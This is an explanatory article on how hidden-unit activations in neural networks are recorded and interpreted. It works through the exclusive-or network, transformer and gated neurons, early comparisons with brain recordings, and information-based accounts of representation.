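# Hidden-Unit Activations as Evidence of Representation in Neural Networks

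## What a hidden unit is and how its activation is recorded

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function that turns an input, such as an image or a sentence, into an output, such as a label or a guess at the next word. It does this in stages, using layers of small computing elements between the input and the output. These elements are called hidden units, or neurons. The number that a hidden unit outputs for a given input is its activation.

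Since the 1980s researchers have recorded the activations of hidden units, much as neuroscientists record the activity of brain cells. They use these numbers to study what a network represents, such as whether something inside a language model stands for the fact that a text is in French. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internals of neural networks, traces the practice back to Geoffrey Hinton and Jeffrey Elman. Hinton showed in 1986 that a network can learn to spread a concept over several units, and in 1991 Elman followed the hidden activations of a small network word by word through a sentence. Networks are now much larger, but the basic record is still a list of numbers for each input. Researchers disagree about what it takes for such a number to count as a representation, and their disagreement is hard to follow without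 knowing where the numbers come from.

### Units, weights and layers

A unit multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds up the results, and adds a constant called the bias. It then passes the total through a fixed nonlinear function to produce its activation. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2024), a standard textbook, gives an example with inputs of 0.5, 0.6 and 0.1, weights of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.9, and a bias of 0.5, so the total is 0.87. The nonlinear function in the example is the sigmoid, which maps any number into the range from 0 to 1 and turns 0.87 into an activation of 0.70. The rectified linear unit, or ReLU, is a simpler and very common choice that leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into 0.

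A layer is a set of such units that all receive the same inputs. One formula covers the whole layer:

h = f(Wx + b)

Here x is the list of inputs, W is a table of weights with one row per unit, b is the list of biases, and f is the nonlinearity, which acts on each unit's total separately. The result h is the layer's activation vector, the list of its units' activations for x. The next layer takes h as its input.

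The weights of a real network are set by training, not by hand. *Learning representations by back-propagating errors* (Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams, 1986) described the training procedure that made networks with hidden layers practical. The procedure compares the network's output with the desired output, works out how each weight contributed to the error, and adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the error. The comparison involves only the outputs, and the training examples specify only the inputs and the desired outputs. The units in between are called "hidden" because the examples don't specify what they should do. The paper introduced them as units "whose actual or desired states are not specified by the task".

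Despite the name, anyone who has the network's weights can compute a hidden unit's activation exactly for any input. In 1986, Rumelhart and colleagues did not count all units between input and output as true hidden units. They excluded the "feature analysers" in older networks called perceptrons because engineers had fixed the analysers' input connections by hand.

### A network with two hidden units

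The exclusive-or function takes two inputs, each 0 or 1, and returns 1 when exactly one of them is 1. It is the classic example of a task that needs hidden units. Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams explain why in *Learning Internal Representations by Error Propagation*, a book chapter also from 1986. The inputs with the least in common have to produce the same output. For example, (0,1) and (1,0) differ in both positions, but both must give 1. A network that connects inputs directly to outputs tends to treat similar inputs similarly, and it cannot compute this function. The purely linear model with the lowest squared error outputs 0.5 for all four inputs.

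Two hidden units are enough to solve the problem. The following network comes from Goodfellow, Bengio and Courville (2016), in *Deep Feedforward Networks*, a chapter of their textbook on deep learning:

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂)

h₂ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1)

output = h₁ − 2h₂

For the input (1,1), the first unit's total is 2 and the second unit's is 1. Both are positive, so ReLU leaves them unchanged, and the output is 2 − 2 × 1 = 0. The same calculation gives the outputs for the other three inputs.

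| Input (x₁, x₂) | Totals before ReLU | Activations (h₁, h₂) | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0, −1) | (0, 0) | 0 |
| (0, 1) | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | 1 |
| (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | 1 |
| (1, 1) | (2, 1) | (2, 1) | 0 |

ReLU changes only one number in the table, turning the −1 in the first row into 0. Without that change, the output for (0,0) would be 2 and the network would fail. More generally, a stack of layers with no nonlinearity between them is equivalent to a single linear layer, which is why every hidden layer of interest includes a nonlinearity.

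A network can solve the same task with different hidden activations. Rumelhart and colleagues drew a network for exclusive-or with one hidden unit. Each input feeds the output unit directly, and the hidden unit comes on only when both inputs are 1 and then suppresses the output. That network gives the same four answers, but its hidden activations are 0, 0, 0 and 1. Training would probably not find either solution. Goodfellow and his co-authors wrote down their weights without training the network, and they warn that gradient descent (the standard training method, which adjusts weights in small steps) would usually not arrive at whole numbers.

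With two units, each activation vector is a point on a plane, called the layer's activation space, with h₁ along one axis and h₂ along the other. A layer with 10,000 units has a 10,000-dimensional activation space, which nobody can picture, but the arithmetic is the same. In the small network, the four inputs produce only three points, because inputs (0,1) and (1,0) both produce the activation vector (1,0). Jurafsky and Martin point out that this merger lets a straight line separate the inputs that should give 1 from those that should give 0.

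A direction in activation space is a weighted combination of units. The network's output is one such combination, h₁ − 2h₂. Another is h₁ − h₂, which takes the values 0, 1, 1 and 1 down the table, so it is 1 whenever at least one input is 1. A basis is a set of directions used as axes to give every point coordinates. The neuron basis uses the units themselves. In this network, the first unit's activation is the number of 1s in the input, and the second unit's is 1 only when both inputs are 1. The axes h₁ − h₂ and h₂ would describe the same points equally well, with coordinates that mean "at least one" and "both". Researchers disagree about which axes to use for large networks, in part because a layer may encode more features than it has units (a possibility called superposition).

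### Making a recording

To record activations, a researcher runs many inputs through the network and stores what the hidden units output. The natural format is a table with one row per input and one column per unit, and the activation column of the exclusive-or table is already a complete recording of that network. Each unit's column lists its activations across all the inputs, which for h₂ were 0, 0, 0 and 1. A row gives the state of the whole layer for one input, such as (2,1) for the input (1,1). To find out what a unit responds to, researchers usually sort its column and look at the inputs with the largest values.

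Researchers can use the rows to train a probe, or decoder, which is a simple model that predicts some property of the input from the activation vector. A probe could easily predict whether both inputs are 1, since h₂ gives the answer directly. No probe could recover which input was 1 when only one of them was, because (0,1) and (1,0) produce identical rows. According to Barez and colleagues, much of the work in language models between 2016 and 2019 tested whether researchers could extract syntactic categories, semantic roles or sentence length from a layer's activations.

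Recording activations takes little code. *NNsight and NDIF* (Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues, 2024), which presents software for such experiments, describes the common pattern, in which the researcher inserts extra code between the steps of the network's computation. This code is usually a hook, a small function that the software calls whenever a chosen part of the network runs. The hook copies the numbers passing through that part without changing the computation. Recording also requires access to the network's internals. The commercial services through which most people use leading models return only outputs, so outside researchers mostly record from models whose weights are free to download.

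A hook can also change the numbers on their way through. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026), an experiment on what language models can report about their own computation, uses temporary hooks of this sort to set selected activations to zero or to swap in others, while the weights stay as they were. These are the two standard interventions:

- **Ablation** sets an activation to zero, or to its average over many inputs, to see what changes in the output. With h₂ set to zero, the exclusive-or network outputs 0, 1, 1 and 2, so only the last answer goes wrong. With h₂ fixed at its average of 0.25, the outputs are −0.5, 0.5, 0.5 and 1.5, and all four move.
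- **Activation patching** replaces an activation with the one recorded on another input. If the network runs on (0,0) but h₁ takes the value 1 that it had on (1,0), the output changes from 0 to 1.

### Where activations sit in a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a vector for each one. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this vector the residual stream. It starts as the token's embedding, a list of numbers that stands for the token. Each layer computes something from the stream and adds the result back in, which Elhage and colleagues describe as reading and writing. After any layer, the stream is therefore the sum of the embedding and the outputs of all the layers so far. After the last layer, the model converts the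 stream into a score for every possible next token.

Attention layers alternate with MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers. Attention layers move information from one token's stream to another's, while MLP layers work on each token separately and contain the hidden units. In its original form, an MLP layer is the kind of network described above. One set of weights produces the totals, ReLU or a similar function turns them into activations, and a second set of weights converts the activations into a vector that the layer adds to the residual stream. According to Elhage and colleagues, the intermediate layer typically has four neurons for every dimension of the stream. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) defines a neuron as a single unit in this intermediate layer and its activation as the number computed after the nonlinearity. Most current work follows this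 definition.

Researchers also record from the residual stream, often called the "hidden state" in papers, although its entries are running sums and not the outputs of units in this sense. The difference affects what a column of the table means. Rotating the residual stream, along with every weight matrix that reads from or writes to it, would not change what the model does, so the individual entries have no special meaning. The middle layer of an MLP can't be rotated this way, because the nonlinearity acts on each unit separately.

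Researchers should therefore report exactly where they placed the hook. *Spontaneous Context Restoration* (2026), a study of how language models recover from corrupted text, stores both the stream after the attention layer has added its output and the attention output alone at each layer. Each is a table with one row per token and one column per dimension. When a model generates text, the rows arrive one at a time. The recording system in *Distributed Interpretability and Control for Large Language Models* (2026) captures one vector per layer for every new token, so a reply of 500 tokens produces a table of 500 rows at each layer.

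### Gated neurons

Most recent models use a more complicated neuron. *GLU Variants Improve Transformer* (Shazeer, 2020) tested gated neurons, which replace the usual single weighted sum with the product of two, one of which first goes through a nonlinearity. This takes three weight matrices per MLP layer instead of two, so Shazeer cut the number of hidden units from 3,072 to 2,048 to keep the number of weights the same. The gated versions still predicted missing text slightly better. Log-perplexity, which measures prediction error, was 1.677 with ReLU and 1.636 with a gated variant called SwiGLU. Shazeer offered no explanation for the improvement. Llama and OLMo models now use SwiGLU, and Gemma models use a similar variant, GEGLU.

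Gerstner and Schütze (2025), in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, spell out what a single gated neuron does. It has three weight vectors, each as long as the residual stream. Two of them produce the activation a from the stream x (after a rescaling step):

a = Swish(w_gate · x) × (w_in · x)

The dot stands for multiplying two lists entry by entry and adding up the results, so each bracket is a weighted sum of the stream's entries. This sum is large when the stream points in the direction of the weight vector. Swish is a smoothed version of ReLU. It leaves large positive numbers nearly unchanged and sends large negative ones nearly to 0, but dips slightly below zero in between. The neuron then adds a × w_out to the residual stream. The vector w_out is the same for every input, and only the multiplier a varies.

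Because a is a product, it can be negative, which is impossible with ReLU. When it is, the neuron subtracts its output vector from the stream. Some made-up values show the four cases:

| Gate sum | Swish of gate sum | Second sum | Activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.76 | 3 | 5.28 |
| 2 | 1.76 | −3 | −5.28 |
| −1 | −0.27 | 3 | −0.81 |
| −1 | −0.27 | −3 | 0.81 |

A gated activation is easiest to record or change at the input to the last weight matrix, often called the down-projection. For example, Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues gave Llama-3.1-8B the prompt "The truth is the" and set three neurons in one layer to 10 at the final token. The meaning of the model's continuation reversed, from "truth" to something like "lie".

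In *GLUScope*, Gerstner and Schütze (2026) ran OLMo-7B over 45,734 texts, a little more than 20 million tokens. The model has 32 layers and more than 300,000 MLP neurons, so a full recording of the neurons' activations would contain over six trillion numbers. Gerstner and Schütze instead kept a summary that counts how often each of the four sign combinations occurred for every neuron. Within each combination, they stored the average and the 16 most extreme values, along with the texts that produced those extremes.

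One neuron in the last layer shows why Gerstner and Schütze separated activations by the signs of the two sums. Its output vector lines up with the token "again". Because its two input vectors are similar, they expected both sums to have the same sign and the activation to be mostly positive. But in 67.7% of its activations, the gate sum was positive and the second sum was negative, which makes the activation negative. The clearest pattern appeared in the 17.34% of cases where both sums were negative. The largest of these activations often occurred where "again" was the right next token or a plausible one, for instance just after "once". These activations are positive, like those from two positive sums, where they found no obvious pattern. A recording that kept only the largest values of the final product would have missed the activations from two negative sums.

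## Why activations are treated like recordings from neurons

Gerstner and Schütze tried to work out what their "again" neuron responds to by collecting the texts that pushed it to extreme values. Neurophysiologists study brain cells in much the same way. They present an animal with one stimulus after another, record how strongly a cell fires each time, and look for what the stimuli that excite it have in common. Between 1986 and 1991, several researchers used this method on small trained networks. They found hidden units that responded to features nobody had built in, and in one case the units behaved much like cells in a monkey's brain.

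### Features that nobody specified

Rumelhart and colleagues argued in 1986 that hidden units "come to represent important features of the task domain", although the training examples never specify those features. On their account, a procedure that determines when a unit should be active also determines what the unit should represent.

In one of their examples, the network receives six 0s and 1s and has to report whether the string is symmetrical about its middle. After 1,425 passes through the 64 possible strings, each of the two hidden units had weights of equal size and opposite sign at mirrored positions. The contributions from a symmetrical string therefore cancel, and both units stay off. The weights on each side of the middle are in the ratio 1:2:4, so the contributions from any other string can't cancel. Any asymmetrical string turns on one of the two units, which then suppresses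 the output. Someone who saw only the activations could discover that both units are off exactly when the string is symmetrical.

In *Learning Distributed Representations of Concepts*, Hinton (1986) gave a network a harder task. It had to learn two family trees with the same structure, one English and one Italian, each with 12 people. Each fact consisted of a person, a relationship and a second person, and the network had to supply the second person given the other two items. Each of the 24 people had their own input unit, as did each of the 12 relationships, so the input did not encode anyone's nationality or age. The person inputs fed one group of 6 hidden units, and the relationship inputs fed another group of 6. Both groups fed a layer of 12 units, then a layer of 6, and finally 24 output units, one per person. Hinton trained the network on 100 of the 104 facts.

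Of the six units for the first person, one mainly separated the English from the Italians. Most of the others did not encode nationality, so an English person and their Italian counterpart had very similar patterns. A second unit encoded generation, with an intermediate activation for the middle generation, and another encoded the branch of the family. None of the six encoded sex, which at first surprised Hinton. This is probably because every relationship word in the task already fixes the sex of the answer (an aunt is a woman), so the sex of the first person adds little. One of the six relationship units encoded only the sex of the answer.

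Hinton trained the network twice and tested it each time on the four facts left out of training. It got all four right in one run and three in the other. The test was small, but a network that had only memorized pairings would have done badly on it, because the right answers had never appeared with those people during training.

Hinton read these features off the incoming weights instead of recording activations. In this network, the two methods give nearly the same information. Only one person input is on at a time, so a unit's total input is the weight from that person plus the bias. The 24 weights therefore give the unit's responses to 24 stimuli, before the nonlinearity. Hinton called each list of weights a "receptive field", the physiologist's term for the range of stimuli that affect a sensory cell. In a network with many active inputs or several layers, the weights show the responses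 less directly, so researchers have to record the activations.

Hinton also avoided the question of whether a network really understands what "old" means. A researcher can instead list the people for whom a unit is active. Each unit then divides the people into two groups, and a good set of units divides them in ways that make the regularities of the task easy to express.

### Clustering the activity of NETtalk

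Inspecting units one by one becomes impractical in larger networks. In *Parallel Networks that Learn to Pronounce English Text*, Sejnowski and Rosenberg (1987) described NETtalk, a network that learned to convert written English into speech sounds. Its input is a window of seven letters, and its 26 output units describe the sound of the middle letter. The version they analysed had 80 hidden units and got 95% of the sounds right on 1,000 common words. About a fifth of the hidden units were highly active for any given input. A few had an obvious role, such as one that responded only to vowels, but most took part in more than one regularity.

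Sejnowski and Rosenberg therefore looked at the whole layer. For each of 79 pairings of a letter with a sound, such as "c" pronounced as "k", they averaged every hidden unit's activation over all the cases. This gave 79 vectors of 80 numbers. They then applied hierarchical clustering, which repeatedly joins the two closest vectors or groups until everything belongs to one tree. The tree's main division completely separated vowels from consonants.

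Sejnowski and Rosenberg repeated the analysis on three networks that started from different random weights. The trained weights were completely different, and they couldn't find units in different networks that had the same function. However, the trees produced by the analysis had the same hierarchy apart from some details.

The division into vowels and consonants might have come from the output code, which described sounds by features such as voicing and tongue height and so already treated the two classes differently. Rosenberg (1987), in *Revealing the Structure of NETtalk's Internal Representations*, used a version that gave each sound its own output unit. The division still appeared in the average activations over 1,000 new words, with only two sounds on the wrong branch.

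The finer branches were less stable. In the first study, vowels grouped next by letter and consonants more by sound, while in Rosenberg's study, vowels grouped by tongue position and consonants by letter. The studies used different output codes, averages and similarity measures, so it is hard to say which caused the change. Rosenberg also traced much of the vowel arrangement to English spelling, since vowels with similar tongue positions tend to share letters. The clusters reflect regularities the network learned from its examples and don't show that it had a model of the mouth.

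### Hidden units and the monkey's parietal cortex

Unlike these researchers, David Zipser and Richard Andersen had brain recordings to compare with their network, and they published the comparison in *Nature* in 1988. They studied how the brain locates a visible object relative to the head. When the eyes move, the object's image moves across the retina even if the object and the head stay still, so the brain has to add the direction of the eyes to the position on the retina. For example, if the eyes are turned 20° to the left, a spot 10° to the right of where they are pointing is 10° to the left of straight ahead.

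Andersen and Zipser (1988), in *The role of the posterior parietal cortex in coordinate transformations*, describe both the recordings and the network. People and monkeys with damage to the posterior parietal cortex can often see normally but can't reach accurately for what they see. Andersen's group recorded from cells in one part of this region, area 7a. They fixed a monkey's head in place, had it look at one of nine points, and flashed a spot at the same place on its retina each time. A cell that registered only retinal position would have responded equally in all nine conditions. One typical cell instead responded strongly when the animal looked up and to the left, and not at all when it looked down and to the right. The cell's receptive field stayed at the same place on the retina, and only the strength of the response changed. Andersen and Zipser modelled this as a product:

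A = G(eₓ, e_y) × W(rₓ, r_y)

A is the firing rate, W is the response to a spot at retinal position r, and G is a multiplier that depends on eye position e. A map of responses across eye positions is called a gain field.

They mapped complete gain fields for 87 neurons. In 16 of them, eye position had no effect on the response to the spot. Of the rest, 55% had planar or largely planar gain fields, meaning that the response rose steadily as the gaze moved in one direction. Many of the others peaked at a particular eye position. None of the cells they tested responded to a fixed place relative to the head regardless of where the eyes pointed. Any one cell's response was therefore ambiguous, and it wasn't obvious how the brain could work out a location from such cells.

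The network had a 10 × 10 grid of input units for the retina and 4 input units for eye position. Zipser and Andersen modelled them on cells in area 7a that respond only to vision or only to eye position. The target was the spot's position relative to the head, which is the sum of its position on the retina and the eye position. After about 1,000 training trials, the network's error was smaller than the 8° spacing of its retinal units. The training did not specify how the hidden units should respond.

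Zipser and Andersen then tested the hidden units as if they were cells, with one stimulus and nine eye positions. The receptive fields stayed fixed on the retina, while eye position changed the strength of the response. In *The Back Propagation Technique For Modeling Cortical Computation*, Zipser (1989) gives figures for two versions of the network. In one, the output units' activity rose steadily with position, and in the other, each output unit had a preferred location.

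| Share of gain fields that were planar | Steady outputs | Preferred-location outputs | Area 7a neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole response, including background activity | 100% | 100% | 80% |
| Response to the spot alone (planar or monotonic) | 78% | 36% | 55% |

The neurons fall between the two versions of the network on the second measure, and Andersen and Zipser suggested that the area may use both kinds of output. Many receptive fields were large and irregular in both the network and the monkey. The hidden units accounted in some detail for about half of the neurons in the area.

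The result is impressive, but parts of it are weaker than they look. Andersen and Zipser compared the receptive fields by eye and described the comparison as qualitative. The model never produced the peaked gain fields that they found in 22% of the recorded cells. Zipser also notes that three of the most complex receptive fields in the comparison belonged to units that had not yet been trained. Their irregular shapes came from random weights, and training tended to smooth such shapes.

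The planar gain fields also result partly from the inputs. In the version with linear eye-position units, a hidden unit's total input for a fixed spot is a constant plus multiples of horizontal and vertical eye position, which is the equation of a plane. The sigmoid can bend the plane but can't put a peak in it, so any such unit would show a roughly planar whole response, trained or not. The firmer result is that a later layer can work out the location from units like these, which answers the question the recordings had raised.

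Zipser reports another experiment in which changing the input affected units and cells similarly. This network had to reproduce the images from two simulated eyes after passing them through a few hidden units. With four hidden units, every unit responded to both eyes, although two could have served each eye. When Zipser replaced the small, regular differences between the two images with large random ones, the units came to respond to only one eye. Similarly, animals whose eyes can't converge lose cells that respond to both eyes.

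### The same units without back-propagation

Back-propagation was an obvious weak point in the comparison. Rumelhart and colleagues had written that it was not a plausible model of learning in brains. It would require detailed error signals to travel backwards along nerve fibres, and each connection would need information about units elsewhere in the network. If only back-propagation could produce such hidden units, their likeness to neurons would depend on a process the cortex probably doesn't have.

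Mazzoni, Andersen and Jordan (1991), in *A more biologically plausible learning rule than backpropagation*, trained similar networks on the same task using a reward. After each attempt, every unit receives the same number r, which is 1 for a perfect answer and close to 0 for a very bad one. An earlier conference paper, *AR-P learning applied to a network model of cortical area 7a* (1990), gives the rule for changing the weight from unit j to unit i:

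Δw = ρ r (xᵢ − pᵢ) xⱼ + λρ (1 − r)(1 − xᵢ − pᵢ) xⱼ

The hidden and output units here fire or stay silent at random. A unit fires with probability pᵢ, and xᵢ is 1 if it fired and 0 if it didn't. Its input is xⱼ, and ρ and λ are constants, typically 0.3 and 0.01. Suppose a unit with a 40% chance of firing does fire, and its input is 1. If the reward r is 0.9, the weight rises by about 0.16, and if r is 0.1, by only about 0.02. Over many trials, the unit becomes more likely to fire or to stay silent, depending on which tends to bring more reward. Apart from the reward, the rule uses only information available at the connection.

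The networks learned the task almost as quickly as with back-propagation. Their hidden units again had roughly planar gain fields and large, complex receptive fields. The trained weights also worked when Mazzoni and colleagues moved them into a back-propagation network.

This shows that the likeness isn't peculiar to back-propagation. Mazzoni and colleagues suggested that it comes from the layered architecture and from training towards a known target. But they kept the task and the general form of the inputs the same, so the experiment can't separate the effect of training from the effect of the input format. It also doesn't show that area 7a learns from a reward of this kind. The new rule is closer to back-propagation than it may seem, since it noisily estimates the gradient that back-propagation calculates exactly.

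### Methods that carry over

In these experiments, researchers used standard methods from neuroscience with little modification.

| Method | In animals or patients | In networks |
|---|---|---|
| Controlled stimuli | Flash a spot at one place on the retina while the monkey looks at nine points | Hold the retinal input fixed and change the eye-position input |
| Tuning curve (response plotted against one property of the stimulus) | Plot a cell's firing rate against eye position | Plot a unit's activation against eye position |
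| Population analysis | Work out the spot's location from many cells together | Cluster NETtalk's 79 vectors |
| Lesion | Observe how parietal damage affects reaching | Damage the weights and measure the errors |

For the lesion test, Sejnowski and Rosenberg added random amounts between -0.5 and 0.5 to NETtalk's weights, whose average size was 0.8. This had little effect on performance, and larger changes made performance decline gradually. After more serious damage, the network relearned its task much faster than it had first learned it from the same level of performance. Ablation is a more precise version of the same test.

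Methods have continued to move between the fields. The review *Analyzing biological and artificial neural networks* (Barrett, Morcos and Macke, 2018) draws on studies that extract simple dynamics from recordings of many neurons and on studies that compare artificial networks by correlating their activity.

### What is easier in a network

A physiologist records from only a small sample of cells, and an electrode may miss those that seldom fire. Andersen and Zipser had complete gain fields for 87 neurons from an area that contains far more. In the network, they could show the gain field of every hidden unit.

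Brain recordings are also noisy. A neuron's firing varies between presentations, so Andersen and Zipser averaged eight presentations for each point on their receptive-field plots. An ordinary network gives the same activations whenever it receives the same input, apart from tiny rounding differences on some hardware. Mazzoni's random units are an exception, and for those the researchers plotted the probability of firing, which the computer had already calculated.

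Researchers can also control the stimulus much better in a network. When a monkey moves its eyes in a lit room, the background shifts across its retina, and a cell might be responding to that shift. To rule this out, Andersen's group recorded many cells in darkness and tested 12 others with prisms, which made the animal turn its eyes while the background stayed at the same place on the retina. Eye position still affected the responses of 11 of those 12 cells. In the network, they could change only the eye-position input.

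Researchers can also change any unit or weight and then undo the change. They can look at the same units before and after training, as Zipser did. They can retrain the network from a new random start, as Sejnowski and Rosenberg did, whereas they can't raise the same monkey again.

This access makes activations easy to measure, but researchers still have to interpret them. All 80 of NETtalk's hidden units could be inspected, yet most had no simple description. A recent language model has far more units, so researchers must also decide which activations to summarize and which inputs to try.

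### Where the likeness breaks down

Neurons communicate mainly through spikes, brief electrical pulses whose timing can matter, whereas a hidden unit outputs a single number. Sejnowski and Rosenberg treated that number as a rough equivalent of a firing rate, which is reasonable for a sigmoid unit because its output ranges from near zero to a fixed maximum. The comparison fits the gated neurons in recent language models less well because their activations can be negative, unlike a firing rate.

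Many networks also don't operate in continuous time. A biological neuron's response to a flash of light builds up and fades over hundreds of milliseconds, while a unit in NETtalk has one value per window of letters and a transformer neuron has one value per token.

The wiring also differs. The layered networks of 1986 had no connections within a layer or from higher layers to lower ones, while the cortex has many of both. Andersen and Zipser listed feedback pathways as one feature a more realistic model would need. Learning differs even more. NETtalk received the correct sound for every letter from the start, while children learn to talk before they learn to read.

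It is also unclear what a hidden unit corresponds to in a brain. Andersen and Zipser matched units with single cells, but Sejnowski and Rosenberg thought that a unit might correspond to a group of neurons, such as a column of cortex. Brain scanners measure activity at an even coarser scale, in voxels, which are small blocks of tissue containing a great many cells. The choice affects what a result means, because responding to several unrelated things would be surprising for a single cell but very ordinary for a voxel.

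Some parts of a network may have no counterpart in the brain. The output units in the area 7a model give the position of a visual stimulus relative to the head, wherever the eyes point, and Andersen's group had never found a cell that does this. Andersen and Zipser suggested that such cells might be in another area. They also considered the possibility that no single cell does this, and that the location might become explicit only in the movement of an eye or a finger.

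### An analogy of method

The analogy required the same methods to work on both networks and brains, but the researchers who made these comparisons did not claim that the networks were realistic brains. Andersen and Zipser wrote that such models were too far removed from real brains to be taken literally, and could offer only general ideas about how parallel networks encode information. Mazzoni and colleagues said much the same of their own network.

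Tuning curves and lesion studies are valid methods for studying hidden units as well as neurons. To measure a tuning curve, a researcher must be able to control the input and record an internal state. A lesion study requires a part that can be damaged and a performance that can get worse. Neither method depends on spikes, feedback or how the system learned, so hidden units have tuning curves in the same sense that neurons do.

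The defence doesn't justify recording from single units in particular. Physiologists record from cells partly because cells are separate physical objects whose signals an electrode can pick up. Hidden units are separate in a weaker sense, because the nonlinearity acts on each one individually, and this may or may not make them the right thing to study. In NETtalk, individual units differed from network to network, but the patterns across groups of units stayed similar. Sejnowski and Rosenberg therefore expected that constant properties in the brain would also be found in groups of cells, not in single neurons or synapses.

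Studying brains and networks with similar methods also doesn't mean that findings about one apply to the other. If a certain kind of cell turns out to guide a monkey's reaching, that is no evidence that a hidden unit with the same tuning affects a network's output, which has to be tested in the network itself. Researchers have tried to establish a stronger likeness by using numerical scores of how closely deep networks match brain activity. Some researchers have asked whether the methods of neuroscience give correct answers even on systems that people already understand.

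Neuroscientists have no settled meaning of "representation" either. In *Use and usability*, Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026) found a recurring idea in neuroscience, computer science and philosophy that a representation must carry information and be useful or usable in some sense. Researchers disagree about what the second condition requires. A gain field shows that a cell's firing carries information about where the eyes are pointing, but it doesn't show whether the rest of the brain uses that information, and the same question arises for every hidden unit.

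## The view that a representation is information that can be read out

Baker and colleagues sort ideas of representation into three levels. At Level 1, an internal state represents whatever it carries information about. At Level 2, the information must also be relevant to the system's goals, or be in a format the system could use. At Level 3, the system must actually use it.

Information can be easy to decode without being useful, or the reverse. When a rat looks for food in a maze, its brain activity may carry detailed information about the texture of the walls. That information could be very easy to decode but no help in finding the food. The signals leaving the retina contain information about which object an animal is looking at, which often matters a great deal, but extracting it takes much more processing.

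The philosophers, neuroscientists and computer scientists who proposed the scheme write that there may be no single concept of representation that even they could all accept, and they don't present Level 3 as the right answer. The levels suit different projects and call for different evidence. Recorded inputs and activations are enough for Level 1 and most of Level 2, but testing for use generally requires changing the activations.

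### What a layer keeps

"Information" has a technical meaning here. The entropy of a variable, H, measures uncertainty about its value in bits. One bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. The mutual information between X and Y is the amount by which learning Y reduces uncertainty about X:

I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y)

H(X|Y) is the average uncertainty about X that remains after learning Y. If X and Y are independent, learning Y doesn't reduce the uncertainty about X, so their mutual information is 0.

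The exclusive-or network with two hidden units is small enough to work this out by hand. If its four input patterns are equally likely, the input holds 2 bits. The activation vectors (0,0) and (2,1) each identify the input pattern completely. The vector (1,0), which occurs half the time, leaves two equally likely patterns, or 1 bit of uncertainty. The average uncertainty is 0.5 bits, so the hidden layer holds 2 − 0.5 = 1.5 bits about the input. The correct answer holds 1 bit, since it is 0 for half of the patterns and 1 for the other half, and both the input and the hidden layer determine it fully. The hidden layer loses half a bit because it doesn't record which input unit was 1 when only one of them was, and the task doesn't depend on that.

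The hidden layer could not have held more than the input. If a network computes Y from X, and then computes Z from Y alone, the data-processing inequality applies:

I(X;Z) ≤ I(X;Y)

Anyone who has Y can compute Z from it, so Z can't contain any information about X that Y doesn't. The same holds for information about the correct answer. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, give the example of a network that has to detect lions in photographs of the savannah. A photograph contains at most one bit of information about whether there is a lion in it, and no layer can add to that.

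The inequality applies only to a layer that all the information must pass through. In the exclusive-or network with a single hidden unit, the inputs also feed the output directly, so the output can be right even though the hidden unit carries only 0.31 bits of information about the answer. Transformers have many such bypasses, because the residual stream runs past every MLP layer and attention brings in information from other tokens. One token's stream can therefore gain information from one layer to the next, although the streams of all the tokens taken together cannot.

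On the information view, any function of the data that isn't constant is a representation of the data. This is why machine learning researchers call every hidden layer a representation of its input, even in an untrained network. The definition is deliberately permissive, so that researchers can ask which representations are better without first arguing about which ones are real. According to the information bottleneck principle, the best representation for a task is sufficient, meaning that it keeps everything relevant to the task, and minimal, meaning that it keeps nothing else. The hidden layer of the exclusive-or network is sufficient but carries half a bit more than the task requires, so it is not minimal, though it still counts as a representation at Level 1.

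The view also ties representation to something measurable. With enough pairs of inputs and activations, a researcher can test whether one depends on the other. The gain fields of area 7a are evidence of this kind.

### Error and ambiguity

The information view cannot account for misrepresentation. Baker and colleagues imagine someone wearing prism glasses that flip the image. At first this person reaches left for objects on the right, and it seems natural to say that their visual system misrepresents where things are. But the flipped signals depend on the positions of objects just as reliably as normal ones do, so the mutual information between signals and positions is the same. Likewise, the output of an exclusive-or network that always gave the wrong answer would carry a full bit of information about the right one.

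The view also doesn't settle which of many correlated things a state represents. Some cells in the visual cortex respond to a bright patch next to a dark one. Such a cell carries information about an edge in the image, the boundary between two objects and a bit of texture, and at Level 1 it represents all of these. The second hidden unit in the exclusive-or network comes on when both inputs are 1. We could equally say that it comes on when the inputs are equal and not both 0, or when their sum is more than 1. NETtalk's vowel clusters are a less artificial example, since they carried information about both spelling and tongue position.

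Mutual information is also symmetric, meaning that I(X;Y) = I(Y;X). If a hidden layer represents a photograph because it carries information about it, the photograph also represents the hidden layer. By the same standard, green leaves represent past sunlight and a fast pulse represents excitement. Someone who only wants to know what information a layer retains can accept these consequences, but they are a much more serious problem for anyone who wants to explain a network's mistakes by saying that it took one thing for another.

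Onoo, Nagano and Kamitani (2025), in *Readout Representation*, try to keep the information view while making room for error. They define what an activation vector represents by what a readout procedure recovers from it, regardless of what caused it:

h represents s if and only if s = π(h)

Here h is the activation vector, s is a signal such as "snake", and π is the readout. The vector misrepresents when π(h) differs from the true signal. Suppose someone sees a rope and reports a snake. If their report is the readout, the activity in their visual cortex represents a snake, although a rope caused it. The definition also covers dreams. If a decoder trained on waking brain activity outputs "dog" when applied to a sleeper, the sleeper's activity represents a dog. Onoo and colleagues don't count this as an error, since there was no stimulus to misrepresent.

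To exclude trivial readouts that give the same result for everything, the proposal requires the system and its readout to be right on at least two inputs with different signals. This condition is weak, because a readout that was right on two such inputs and wrong on all others would pass. The researcher also chooses both the readout and the set of possible signals, so the proposal does little to resolve ambiguity. For example, a researcher would recover either tongue position or spelling from NETtalk's vowels, depending on which decoder they built.

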